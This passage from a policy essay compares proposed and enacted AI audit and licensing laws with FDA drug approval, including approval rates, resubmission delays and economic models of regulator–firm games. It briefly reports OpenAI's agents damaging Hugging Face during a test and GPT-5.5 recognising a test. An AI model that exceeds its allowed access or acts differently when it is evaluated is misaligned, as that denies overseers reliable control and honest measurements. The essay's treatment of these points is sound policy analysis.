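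### Illinois: a yearly audit backed by fines

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require them to hire an independent auditor. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits are not due until 2028.

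The audit requirement applies to frontier model developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A model counts as frontier if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The act covers any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, even if the developer is based elsewhere, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Leaving the market would be costly, since lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois.

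The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, a narrower question than whether a model is safe to release. The act follows a California law under which large developers write and publish their own safety frameworks, so much of the audit will probably concern whether a company kept its own promises. A company that promised little could pass easily.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company that needs an audit, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. The European Union could fine the same company at least five times as much.

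A yearly audit will also often come too late to affect a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra between April and September 2026, so one audit could cover three flagship models, two of them already replaced. Development may also be getting faster. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

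### California: rules for auditors

California already had a frontier AI law, SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. The report concludes that the state needs a stronger supply of outside assessment. Two laws completed on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, are meant to help provide it.

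SB 813 creates a category of state-designated auditors called independent verification organizations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for choosing them and procedures for removing them. The audited company may pay the auditor a market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the company can't control the auditor.

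The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary in its press release. A developer can therefore choose not to hire one of these auditors, or release a model after an unfavourable audit.

If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the law treats an audit performed to one of its standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A favorable audit could help the developer defend itself. But an unfavorable one could help the person suing, so a developer that expects a bad result has a reason not to ask for an audit.

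An earlier draft offered developers much more. Under that draft, as described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models and withdraw certification from models that fell short. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. Developers would have had a strong reason to seek certification and to repair a model that was about to lose it. But a lenient certifier could have made it harder for victims to win against a careless developer, and the legislature dropped the idea.

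AB 1405 regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer or conduct the audits the law covers. The auditor must give the audited company a report with a signed statement that the audit followed the law. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove an offender from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

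These penalties apply to auditors who break the rules and don't require a company to fix anything after a sound but unfavourable audit. The final bill also has weaker independence rules than an early version, which barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could still go easy on a company in the hope of working there later.

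### Federal proposals to stop a model

Federal proposals to license AI predate these state laws. According to *Certified Safe*, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in September 2023 that called for licences conditional on risk management, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting. The licensing body would also have been able to audit applicants.

In September 2025 the two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Energy Department would test advanced models. The government had depended on developers to volunteer for testing, but the bill as introduced prohibited them from deploying such a model unless they took part in the programme and provided the information officials requested. It did not require a good test result for deployment, so the testers would not have had a veto.

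The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would combine private audits with an emergency government power. Sexton (2026) explains in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the government would license independent verification organizations to check developers' safety claims and procedures. An organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model, even during development.

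Such a rule might have changed how the Fable 5 case began, since officials acted on a warning from Amazon. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed auditor would have had to judge whether the flaw posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would have counted against finding that it did. But the Secretary would still have made the final decision. Sexton also objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model's public release, whether to block it.

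In July, House members proposed another emergency power in the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let officials order a company to shut down a model that endangered human life or the economy. A shutdown order could limit the damage from a model on the company's servers, but it would do little about weights that other people had already downloaded.

In September a bipartisan group of senators discussed a power to block unsafe models before release. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, companies would have been able to challenge a block in federal court. Congress then left for its pre-election break, and by 28 October lawmakers had not taken the proposal further.

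### What approval regulation would require

These proposals leave open how an agency would decide whether a model was safe enough. Two academic works from 2024 address this in more detail.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test a product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They stress that the testing and the veto support each other. A firm tests more, and follows the regulator's methods more closely, when it can't sell the product otherwise. It also has reason to keep the regulator's trust if most of its profit comes from new products, all of which need approval.

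They then ask whether the conditions that make this work for drugs also hold for frontier AI.

| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule | A model whose risks change with further training or new tools |
| Identifiable firms | Each application has a known sponsor | The main developers are known, but many other firms modify and deploy their models |
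| Tests that measure the risk | Many harms, such as liver damage, are well studied | Some harms have never happened, and nobody can assign them a reliable probability |
| Testing the regulator can see | Trials are registered and many outsiders take part | Developers share little about their internal tests |
| Development the regulator can see | Firms struggle to sell new drugs in secret | A firm could hide a model, though large training runs need large data centres |

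Rejecting an AI model also offers less protection than rejecting a drug. A rejected drug usually goes unused, but someone can steal a rejected model, or its developer can keep using it internally. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should also need approval for large training runs. The Hugging Face break-in two years later supports their concern, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test.

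They compare attacks by testers with the stress tests that regulators run on banks. Both are good at exploring dangers that people have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not yet exist. The main obstacles they see are the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They don't conclude that approval is impossible, because drug regulation also developed over decades. But they acknowledge that if regulators learn gradually, a catastrophe might come before they have learned enough.

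*Certified Safe* is more optimistic and sets out a full procedure, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft:

1. A developer that plans to use more than a set amount of computing power applies for a training authorization. It describes the model, the timetable and the abilities it expects, and the regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures.
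2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer and the regulator make sure that the experiments have been done properly and that the results meet the requirements.
4. If they do, the regulator issues a deployment card that sets out how the developer may release the model and what protections it must maintain afterwards.

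The second stage is the most useful for a developer that may need to make repairs. Suppose the regulator requires, during Kestrel's training, that no universal jailbreak found by the testers work on more than 5% of prohibited requests. The developer can then build and test its classifier against that limit months before launch. Under the American federal review of 2026, by contrast, a company might never learn its model's score.

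*Certified Safe* lists five challenges of its own. A developer might deploy a model without permission, for example inside the company. The regulator's list of requirements might be incomplete, or some requirements might have no reliable experiment to test them. A threshold based on computing power might catch the wrong models. The process might also slow American innovation too much. The incomplete list and the lack of reliable experiments overlap with Carpenter and Ezell's main doubt. These two challenges are the most serious, because a developer could pass every test on the list and still release a dangerous model.

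### A court order or a regulator's order

Anthropic has supported more than one way of stopping a release. On 15 October 2026, it wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had convened a panel of experts on AI safety rules. According to CNA, the company proposed in the letter that officials who find a serious risk when reviewing a model could go to court to stop its release. It also opposed requiring developers to build kill switches for whole models, preferring narrower measures such as disabling one AI agent or cutting off one customer.

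KTVU reported that Dario Amodei, in his essay of 30 November, called for mandatory testing and for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. This goes further than the October letter because it covers training as well as release. It also replaces a judgement about "serious risk" with a comparison between a model's abilities and its protections, which an agency could make without going to court first.

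Companies can usually challenge an agency's order in court, so a judge might make the final decision under either approach. The approaches differ in who has to go to court and whether customers can use the model in the meantime. If government testers find a jailbreak in Kestrel five days before launch, a court-order system gives officials five days to prepare a case and persuade a judge. If they fail, Kestrel launches. If an agency can issue the order itself, Kestrel remains unreleased while its developer repairs it or appeals.

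When the evidence is incomplete, an unsafe model is therefore more likely to be released under the court design, and a safe model is more likely to be blocked under the agency design. A court could reduce the risk of releasing an unsafe model by issuing a short temporary order to block it, but a judge with little technical knowledge would still depend on the testers' evidence, some of which might be classified.

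Anthropic's proposal to involve a court would protect its own interests. In June the Commerce Department gave the company no hearing before the order against Fable 5. In court, officials would have had to show a judge Amazon's findings, and Anthropic could have answered with its tests of other models. The proposal would also make it harder for officials to act on weak evidence against any developer.

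OpenAI has supported licensing in principle. *Certified Safe* quotes Sam Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, in which he backed risk assessments before deployment as part of licensing requirements. OpenAI later objected to making the GPT-5.6 hold a permanent process. These positions are compatible, because a company can want licences with written rules and still object to officials approving its customers one by one.

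The table sets out who could stop a model under each design.

| Design | Who could stop the model | What the developer could do after a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody through the audit, though the attorney general can seek fines | Correct the fault, or risk a fine |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Ignore the finding |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, after an auditor's warning | Comply with the order; Sexton describes no appeal |
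| Senate proposal, September 2026 | The federal government | Challenge the block in federal court |
| Anthropic's letter, October 2026 | A court, at the government's request | Argue against the order in court |
| *Certified Safe* | The regulator, by withholding the deployment card | Meet the remaining requirements |

A developer that thinks a finding is wrong can use a right of appeal, but one that accepts the finding needs a right to revise its model and have the fix tested quickly. The reported terms of the Senate proposal include a court challenge but no deadline for a retest. Sexton comes closer to a retest deadline when he says that any decision to block a model should have a time limit and be as reversible as possible.

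### What mandatory review would add

The simplest argument for mandatory review is that a developer can withdraw from a voluntary one. Sexton points out that Americans would not accept voluntary review for other products that could cause serious harm. He also says that US CAISI's budget of $15 million is too small for systematic testing, and he wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year.

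Sexton also argues that the government already has a veto in practice and, without a law, uses it unpredictably. For example, officials withdrew Fable 5 but left GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, on the market. His comparison is imperfect because Amazon had reported a flaw in only one of the models. Still, no rule available to Anthropic or OpenAI explained the difference.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) says that rich technology companies often treat fines as an ordinary expense, whereas a company that can't sell without approval has a strong motive to comply. Such companies could easily treat the Illinois penalties as an expense too. The institute adds that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. Requiring approval before release might likewise lead AI developers to gather evidence about their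 models that they otherwise would not.

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, object to letting companies decide alone how much risk everyone else should bear. They want government, academia and civil society to help set the thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable. This matters for Amodei's proposal too, because if the law adopted each company's own thresholds, a company could make its models legal by loosening them. Several companies have already loosened the thresholds in their voluntary frameworks.

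### Delay and the shortage of reviewers

Opponents worry most about delay. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering a rule that advanced AI systems be "proven safe", and compared it to drug review. Castro replied in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that developers often produce new models within months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. *Certified Safe* recommends the FAA's procedure.

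*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do even more harm than delaying a medical treatment, because the model might speed up work across the economy, including drug discovery, fraud detection and the search for software vulnerabilities. Delay does cause harm, but customers can usually keep using the previous model, so they lose only the improvement. The GPT-5.6 hold lasted just 13 days. A review that takes weeks would do far less harm than Castro's comparison with aircraft suggests.

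Carpenter and Ezell note that the main costs of approval come from the experiments that precede the decision, and large AI developers already do many of these. A fixed deadline would limit the delay from the decision itself, but an understaffed regulator would then have to choose between approving models it had not properly examined and rejecting safe ones as a precaution.

The staff shortage could become severe. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which would average roughly 57 new models a year between those dates. *Certified Safe* had expected a regulator to have few models to review. By comparison, US CAISI had done a total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Congress could raise the threshold as computing becomes cheaper, but models below the new threshold may still be dangerous.

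Licensed private auditors could do some of the work, and Sexton thinks they might be less exposed to political pressure than a government agency. But developers would pay them, and they would have more difficulty getting classified information. Sexton and Castro both support more money for US CAISI. Castro wants the institute to keep working with companies voluntarily, but a regulator would need a larger staff just as much.

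### Political misuse and free speech

Both sides cite Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War as evidence. Castro warns that a government with approval power could have held up all of Anthropic's commercial models. Sexton asks whether the dispute made officials more willing to act against Fable 5, and concludes that the country needs a law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in July 2026 that nobody knew what had made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough.

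The disagreement is about whether a law would restrain officials or give them another way to target companies. A published standard, written reasons and a fast appeal would make it harder to single out one company, and developers had none of these in June. But a law that let officials block any model posing a "serious risk" would leave them much room for judgement, and courts often defer to the government on national security. A more precise standard would protect better against misuse, but nobody yet knows how to measure the worst risks precisely.

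Castro also argues that AI models are information products, more like publications than medicines. The United States generally punishes harmful speech, such as fraud or defamation, after the fact and does not require approval beforehand. Even the narrow rule that makes former national security officials submit their books for review has caused years of disputes.

The comparison fits a chatbot's answers better than it fits an agent that can break into a computer network. A review limited to hacking and weapons would also raise fewer speech concerns than the Chinese system, which tests political answers. The objection is probably strongest for a developer that publishes weights, because the government would be stopping publication itself. Punishment afterwards is also least useful for this kind of release.

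### Small firms and foreign models

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval would protect the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and survive delays that would ruin a start-up. A high threshold would help smaller companies, as with the Illinois audit, which applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But a revenue threshold would exempt a small company with a dangerous model, and a computing threshold would still cover a small company that reached the frontier. *Certified Safe* accepts that smaller organisations may need subsidies to meet the costs.

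Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best in an industry with a few large firms, because a regulator can watch them more easily. This makes the objection harder to dismiss, since a government that wanted to keep approval practical would have less reason to welcome new competitors.

Castro's last objection is that foreign developers would face fewer constraints, and that anyone could still download their open models. For hosted models, the government could require any company, American or foreign, to get approval before selling access in the United States. Strict rules in one country also don't always lead others to adopt weaker ones. Carpenter and Ezell describe how European drug regulation, long looser than American, tightened until many observers considered it the stricter of the two.

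Open weights are a harder problem because an American rule could stop only American developers from publishing dangerous models. Mandatory review would still reduce the number of dangerous models in circulation and might give defenders more time to prepare. How much time depends on how far foreign open models are behind the American models under review.

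## Drug approval in the United States: a gate that returns applications for repair

Supporters and opponents of licensing for AI both compare it to drug approval, which has a far longer record than any review of AI models. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve new medicines, and when it turns down an application, it tells the company what is wrong and lets it apply again. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) covers 302 drugs with new active ingredients that companies first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012. The FDA turned down 151 of them at first but had approved 71 of those by June 2013.

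### From the first trials to a decision

A drug takes about eight years on average to get from its first tests in people to approval, and only about one in six that start those tests gets there. The main steps are these:

1. The company plans its trials and can discuss them with the FDA. At the end of Phase 2, before the large Phase 3 trials begin, the two sides can meet to settle the design of those trials and the results that would support approval.
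2. The company submits its application, which starts the review clock. FDA staff check whether the application is complete enough to review, and may refuse to accept it.
3. Reviewers examine the evidence on safety, effectiveness, manufacturing and the proposed label. They inspect factories and put questions to the company.
4. The FDA either approves the drug or sends a complete response letter. The letter describes the faults and recommends what the company should do about them.
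5. The company can correct the faults and resubmit. The FDA aims to decide on a Class 1 resubmission, which deals with minor matters, within two months, and on a Class 2 resubmission, which deals with major ones, within six.

The FDA refused to accept 73 of 1,180 new drug applications (6.2%) at the second step, according to *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*.

In 2008, the FDA aimed to decide on 90% of applications within 10 months in the first full review, or within six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Priority drugs treat serious conditions and appear to be much better than existing treatments. If the FDA misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market. By contrast, De Mooy's proposal for AI would release a model by default if the reviewer ran out of time.

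A company can revise and resubmit an application repeatedly. *An Evaluation of US Food and Drug Administration’s Program* covers 260 applications to register HIV drugs for use in poorer countries, some of them for generic versions. The FDA sent at least one complete response letter for 95 of these applications, at least two for 42, and six for one. The most common reasons for the letters concerned manufacturing and chemistry.

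### What the 2008 change of letter altered

Before 2008, the FDA had two kinds of letter for drugs it would not yet approve, "approvable" and "not approvable". *Independent Evaluation of FDA's First Cycle Review Performance* (2006), a study by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton for the FDA, counted 23 drugs in its sample that still lacked approval. The FDA had classed 20 of them as approvable and three as not approvable.

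The complete response letter dropped this grading. *Study Shows Impact of Complete Response Letters on Approval Times* (2013), from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, calls the new letter more descriptive than the old ones. The FDA's centre for biological medicines was already using the term "complete response" for its own letters. The change didn't weaken the FDA's approval power, and it gave companies no new right to revise, since they had been resubmitting failed applications for years.

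Outsiders did lose a rough signal of how close a drug was to approval. Analysts at the research group Datamonitor tried to infer it from companies' press releases. If a company stressed that it needed no new clinical trials, they expected a delay of 7 to 14 months. If it was vague about this, they assumed it needed new trials.

### How many applications succeed

Three counts give broadly similar results. The last row is Datamonitor's count, as RAPS reported it.

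| Applications | Approved at the first decision | Approved by the end of the study | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77, submitted in fiscal years 2002 to 2004 | 47% | 70% | Booz Allen Hamilton |
| 302, first submitted from October 2000 to September 2012 | 50% | 73.5% | Sacks and colleagues |
| 346, submitted after 1 October 2008 | 58% | 81% | RAPS |

The rise from row to row is only weak evidence that approval became easier or that the new letter helped, because the samples overlap in time and Datamonitor's count appears to include drugs whose active ingredients were already on the market. All three counts end by mid-2013, so they may not match the FDA's current record.

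A drug's chance of approval at the first decision depends partly on how badly patients need it. Sacks and colleagues found that the FDA approved 68% of priority drugs at the first decision and 40% of the others. The rate was 72% for cancer drugs and 31% for drugs for lung disease and allergies. Patients with a serious illness and no good treatment may reasonably accept risks that people with hay fever would not, so a low approval rate in one field doesn't show that its drugs are more dangerous.

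Companies resubmitted 87 of the 151 drugs that failed at first. The FDA approved 55 of these at the second attempt and another 16 later, or 82% of those resubmitted. The companies presumably gave up on many of the weakest drugs, so the second attempt looks easier than it would be for a typical rejected drug.

### Which faults companies could repair

After a rejection, a company's chances of approval depended heavily on the kind of fault. The table combines counts published by Sacks and colleagues, with the first and last rows calculated by subtraction.

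| Serious faults in the first application | Drugs | Later approved |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing or labelling only | 23 | 19 (83%) |
| Safety only | 39 | 24 (62%) |
| Effectiveness only | 48 | 15 (31%) |
| Safety and effectiveness | 41 | 13 (32%) |

A drug company can clean up a factory or rewrite a label, and it can make some risky drugs acceptable with warnings and programmes that control their use. But reapplying will seldom help if the drug barely works.

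The FDA rejected many drugs because the evidence was too poor to show whether they were safe or effective. In 24 cases, the company had not established the right dose. In 20, the trials measured something that didn't show a meaningful benefit to patients, such as an early response that might not last. Other trials gave inconsistent results or enrolled patients unlike those who would take the drug. Such a rejection is hard to call correct or false because it leaves open whether the drug is safe and effective, but it gives the company a reason to find out.

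In Booz Allen Hamilton's main analysis, 20 of the 37 applications that needed more than one review cycle had serious faults in only one area. These 20 were split almost evenly among safety, effectiveness and manufacturing.

The FDA eventually approved some drugs even though the company hadn't repaired the fault. Booz Allen Hamilton found that companies settled only about half of the critical problems unrelated to manufacturing by doing what the FDA had asked. They settled the rest by another route or by promising to study the drug further once it was on sale. One drug caused a chemical element to build up in the body, and new data didn't settle what the consequences would be. The FDA approved it on condition that the company study the long-term effects. In another case, the new safety data were still inconclusive, and a senior official approved the drug without requiring further study of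 the problem.

The evidence on faults in applications comes almost entirely from the FDA's side. In Sacks and colleagues' study, FDA reviewers classified the faults, and Booz Allen Hamilton relied on the agency's files and interviews with FDA staff. A company might have blamed some of the same failures on unclear advice from the FDA.

### The time another cycle takes

Sacks and colleagues found that drugs rejected at first and later approved were delayed by a median of 435 days after the first rejection, with a range of 47 days to about six and a half years. In Datamonitor's later sample, the median delay was 4.4 months for Class 1 resubmissions and 13 months for Class 2. If the FDA used its full review time of two months for Class 1 and six months for Class 2, the companies' own work took slightly more than half of the median delay in each class.

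Some of this delay was probably avoidable. In one of Booz Allen Hamilton's cases, the FDA told a company shortly before the decision date that its factory was unacceptable and some data were missing. The company supplied a suitable factory and the data about a month after the rejection. Another company corrected its manufacturing faults and resubmitted in about 20 days. A warning three or four weeks earlier might have let both companies avoid a second review cycle and get the drugs to patients sooner.

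Reviewers' workload may have caused other delays. The FDA received two to three times as many applications in the last quarter of the year as in any other, and approved 26% of them at the first decision, compared with 64% for the rest of the year. Staff thought the late applications were worse, but Booz Allen Hamilton found similar numbers and kinds of problems in both groups and suspected that reviewers had too much work. If so, some companies failed the first time because they applied when reviewers were busy.

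### Early meetings and experienced companies

At the first decision, the FDA approved 52% of the 46 drugs whose companies had met with it at the end of Phase 2, compared with 29% of drugs without such a meeting. The meeting held shortly before submission had a weaker association with approval, at 47% with the meeting and 33% without. That later meeting was mostly about the application's format, and it took place after the company had finished its main trials and could no longer redesign them.

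Companies that already had an approved drug also succeeded the first time more often, in 51% of cases compared with 30% for newcomers. FDA reviewers said that newcomers often didn't know the rules and sent in poor applications.

Neither comparison proves a cause. The samples were too small for statistical tests, and a well-run company may be more likely both to ask for a meeting and to run good trials. Booz Allen Hamilton's most striking result is even less reliable. The firm judged communication between the FDA and the company effective in 15 applications, of which 13 succeeded the first time, and ineffective in 18, of which none did. But one of its signs of ineffective communication was that the FDA first raised a major problem in its decision letter, and an application that the FDA approved could hardly show that sign.

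Among applications with a serious problem that the FDA and the company had identified before submission, 71% still had the problem at the first decision. Booz Allen Hamilton listed possible explanations but had not asked the companies. The FDA may not have made clear how serious the problem was, or the company may have disagreed. Some companies may have been unwilling to postpone their applications, and others may have wanted a full review first so that they could fix all the faults together.

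### Evidence on safety

The approval rates and delays above don't show how many patients the review process protected. The closest evidence in Sacks and colleagues' study comes from trials of 11 rejected drugs, in which more patients died taking the drug than taking the comparison treatment. The FDA had approved none of the 11 by the end of the study. Some of the differences in deaths may have been due to chance, but a regulator without approval power could not have kept these drugs off the market while it waited for better evidence.

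Trials also miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites research showing that about a third of new treatments approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action, most often a new boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning. Few of these problems were bad enough to end sales. Of the approved drugs in Sacks and colleagues' sample, only one, the painkiller valdecoxib, was off the market for safety reasons by the end of the study.

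### Do deadlines lead to unsafe approvals?

The FDA's deadlines date from a 1992 law under which drug companies pay fees and the agency accepts goals for how quickly it reviews drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. In 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs, so the agency had a strong interest in keeping the arrangement.

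In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter of Harvard, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and two colleagues published a study linking these deadlines to safety problems. Among drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, 14% of those approved just before a deadline later received a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 3% of the others.

The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the figures. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also said that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's corrected data were in his deadline group, so the two sides probably defined "just before" differently.

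That July, Carpenter admitted missing four or five boxed warnings, but said many were also missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13 drugs) and 5% of 226 others (about 11). With so few cases, a handful of corrections reduced the ratio between the two percentages from almost five to about three.

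*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) re-examined the question using a longer sample and more measures of harm, including safety alerts. It again found that decisions clustered before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because staff have too little time near a deadline to work out the drug's label and a plan for managing its risks.

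Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that this analysis also contained data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and added other plausible factors, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". The critics were not neutral, because Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had already written the agency's reply to the 2008 study. But Carpenter had conceded errors once before, and the objection about alternative explanations is serious. For example, reviewers may take longer over drugs with doubtful evidence. Those drugs would then reach the deadline more often and also cause more trouble later, even if the deadline itself did no harm.

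The effect of deadlines on speed is therefore much better established than their effect on safety. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that deadlines could be worthwhile even if they cause some bad approvals, because patients get good drugs sooner. If their proposed explanation is right, settling the label and the safety plan earlier in the review could be a modest remedy.

### What carries over to AI

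A company that resubmits a drug application may add a new trial, improve its factory or change the label, but the drug's composition normally stays the same, so the earlier trials still count. An AI developer often changes the product itself. If the developer of Kestrel, the hypothetical model used earlier, retrains it to remove a dangerous behaviour, the old tests were run on a different model, and the reviewer may have to repeat many of them. Replacing a classifier without changing the model is closer to the drug case, because the earlier measurements of the model's capabilities remain valid.

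An AI reviewer could use this difference to sort resubmissions into two classes, as the FDA does. It might retest Kestrel's new classifier within a few days and take longer to review a retrained Kestrel. The class should depend on how much the change could affect the model's behaviour, since a small amount of extra training can alter a model a great deal.

Harm is also harder to measure in AI, as Carpenter and Ezell pointed out. Researchers in a drug trial can count strokes, infections and deaths, but nobody can run a trial in which members of the public try to build a biological weapon with a model's help. GPT-5.5 also showed signs of recognising a test, which a drug can't do.

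Repairs to drug applications also differ from repairs to AI models. Doctors and patients want to avoid harm, so a warning label can make a risky drug acceptable. But an attacker who wants to cause harm will ignore a warning and look for a way around a classifier. Of the drugs turned down only for safety faults, 62% were later approved, and that figure may overstate how often AI models that fail for similar reasons can be repaired.

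Drugs also take much longer to develop than AI models. A delay of 435 days is about 15% of the eight years a drug typically takes to get from first human tests to approval. OpenAI released three flagship models within about five months in 2026, so a model delayed by 435 days could be several generations old at release. For a model that took six months to develop, a 15% delay would be about four weeks. That is enough time to replace and retest a classifier, but may be too little to retrain a large model and repeat every test.

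These differences matter less for agreeing on the tests early. *Certified Safe* proposes that a regulator list its requirements while a model is still in training, much as the FDA can settle the design of Phase 3 trials with a company before they begin. UK AISI's three months of work on GPT-5's safeguards had some of the same advantages, because OpenAI could make repairs before the product was finished. But drug companies often applied with problems they already knew about, even though the FDA could reject their applications. An AI developer whose reviewers can only advise has less reason to fix a known problem before launch.

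## How each design changes what developers submit

Reviewers see only the models that developers choose to submit. A developer that expects a weak model to fail may repair it first, test it for longer or drop it. If failing has few consequences, the developer may submit the model anyway and wait for the reviewer's comments. Economists have studied these choices mainly in drug approval, where a company pays for the tests and a regulator with different interests makes the decision.

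### A company that knows more than the regulator

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) describes a game between a company and a regulator that can veto its product. Neither knows exactly how good the product is, but the company starts with a better estimate. The company can run up to two tests, one after the other, and the regulator sees each result. At any stage the company can submit the product or withdraw it. If it submits, the regulator accepts or rejects the product, and the game ends. Both sides prefer good products, but the regulator has a higher standard. The company pays for each test and for the submission.

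This hypothetical example illustrates the regulator's difficulty. Suppose a company with a strong product starts as if it had seen 3 successes in 10 trials, and a company with a weak product starts as if it had seen 2 in 10. The regulator wants an expected success rate of at least 0.32. Each test adds one trial to the company's record.

| Test record | Strong product | Weak product |
|---|---|---|
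| No tests | 3/10 = 0.30 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| One success | 4/11 = 0.36 | 3/11 = 0.27 |
| One success, one failure | 4/12 = 0.33 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| Two successes | 5/12 = 0.42 | 4/12 = 0.33 |

After two successes, the regulator can accept either a strong or a weak product. After one success, it wants only the strong product, but the two have the same record. If it accepted every product with one success, all the companies with weak products would submit, and if it rejected them all, it would lose the strong ones. Unless strong products are common enough to justify accepting them all, the regulator accepts only some, at a rate that leaves a company with a weak product little to gain from submitting early. This keeps out the worst products but not those just below its standard, so the regulator makes both false approvals and false rejections.

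Carpenter and Ting assume that large, experienced companies can test more cheaply than small ones. In their model, after a short period of testing, false approvals are more likely for large companies' products, and false rejections are more likely for small companies' products. A small company with a weak product finds a second test expensive, so it is tempted to submit after one success. The regulator expects this and rejects more of these early submissions, including good ones.

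The pattern reverses after long testing. A small company that pays for another test after a failure shows that it believes in its product, so the regulator accepts more of the company's submissions, including some weak products. A high submission cost also makes a submission more credible, and therefore more likely to succeed, whether or not the product is good.

An earlier working paper, *A Theory of Approval Regulation* (Carpenter and Ting, 2004), found that large companies' products generally do better even when the regulator is not captured, meaning that it does not serve the industry it oversees. A higher approval rate for the largest AI developers would therefore not by itself show favouritism.

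The evidence for the theory is mixed. Carpenter and Ting tested it on FDA approvals, treating large later changes to a drug's label or its withdrawal abroad as signs of a false approval. Among large companies, the more experienced ones had fewer such approvals for drugs with long development times, as the theory predicts. The theory predicts the opposite for drugs with short development times, but the data clearly supported this in only one group of 18 drugs.

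In this game, the regulator either approves or rejects a product. The company can learn more about the product but cannot change it, and the regulator cannot ask for another test.

### Asking once or asking for more

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) compares reviewers with different powers to demand evidence. In the paper's theory, a company does research continuously and everyone sees the results. The company wants approval whether or not the product is good, and gives up when more research no longer seems worth the cost.

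A reviewer who must decide at once will approve if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Suppose approving a good product brings a benefit of 1 and approving a bad one does harm of 9. The reviewer breaks even when the product is 90% likely to be good, because 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. If the harm is 99, the break-even point rises to 99%.

| Arrangement | When the reviewer approves | When the company gives up |
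|---|---|---|
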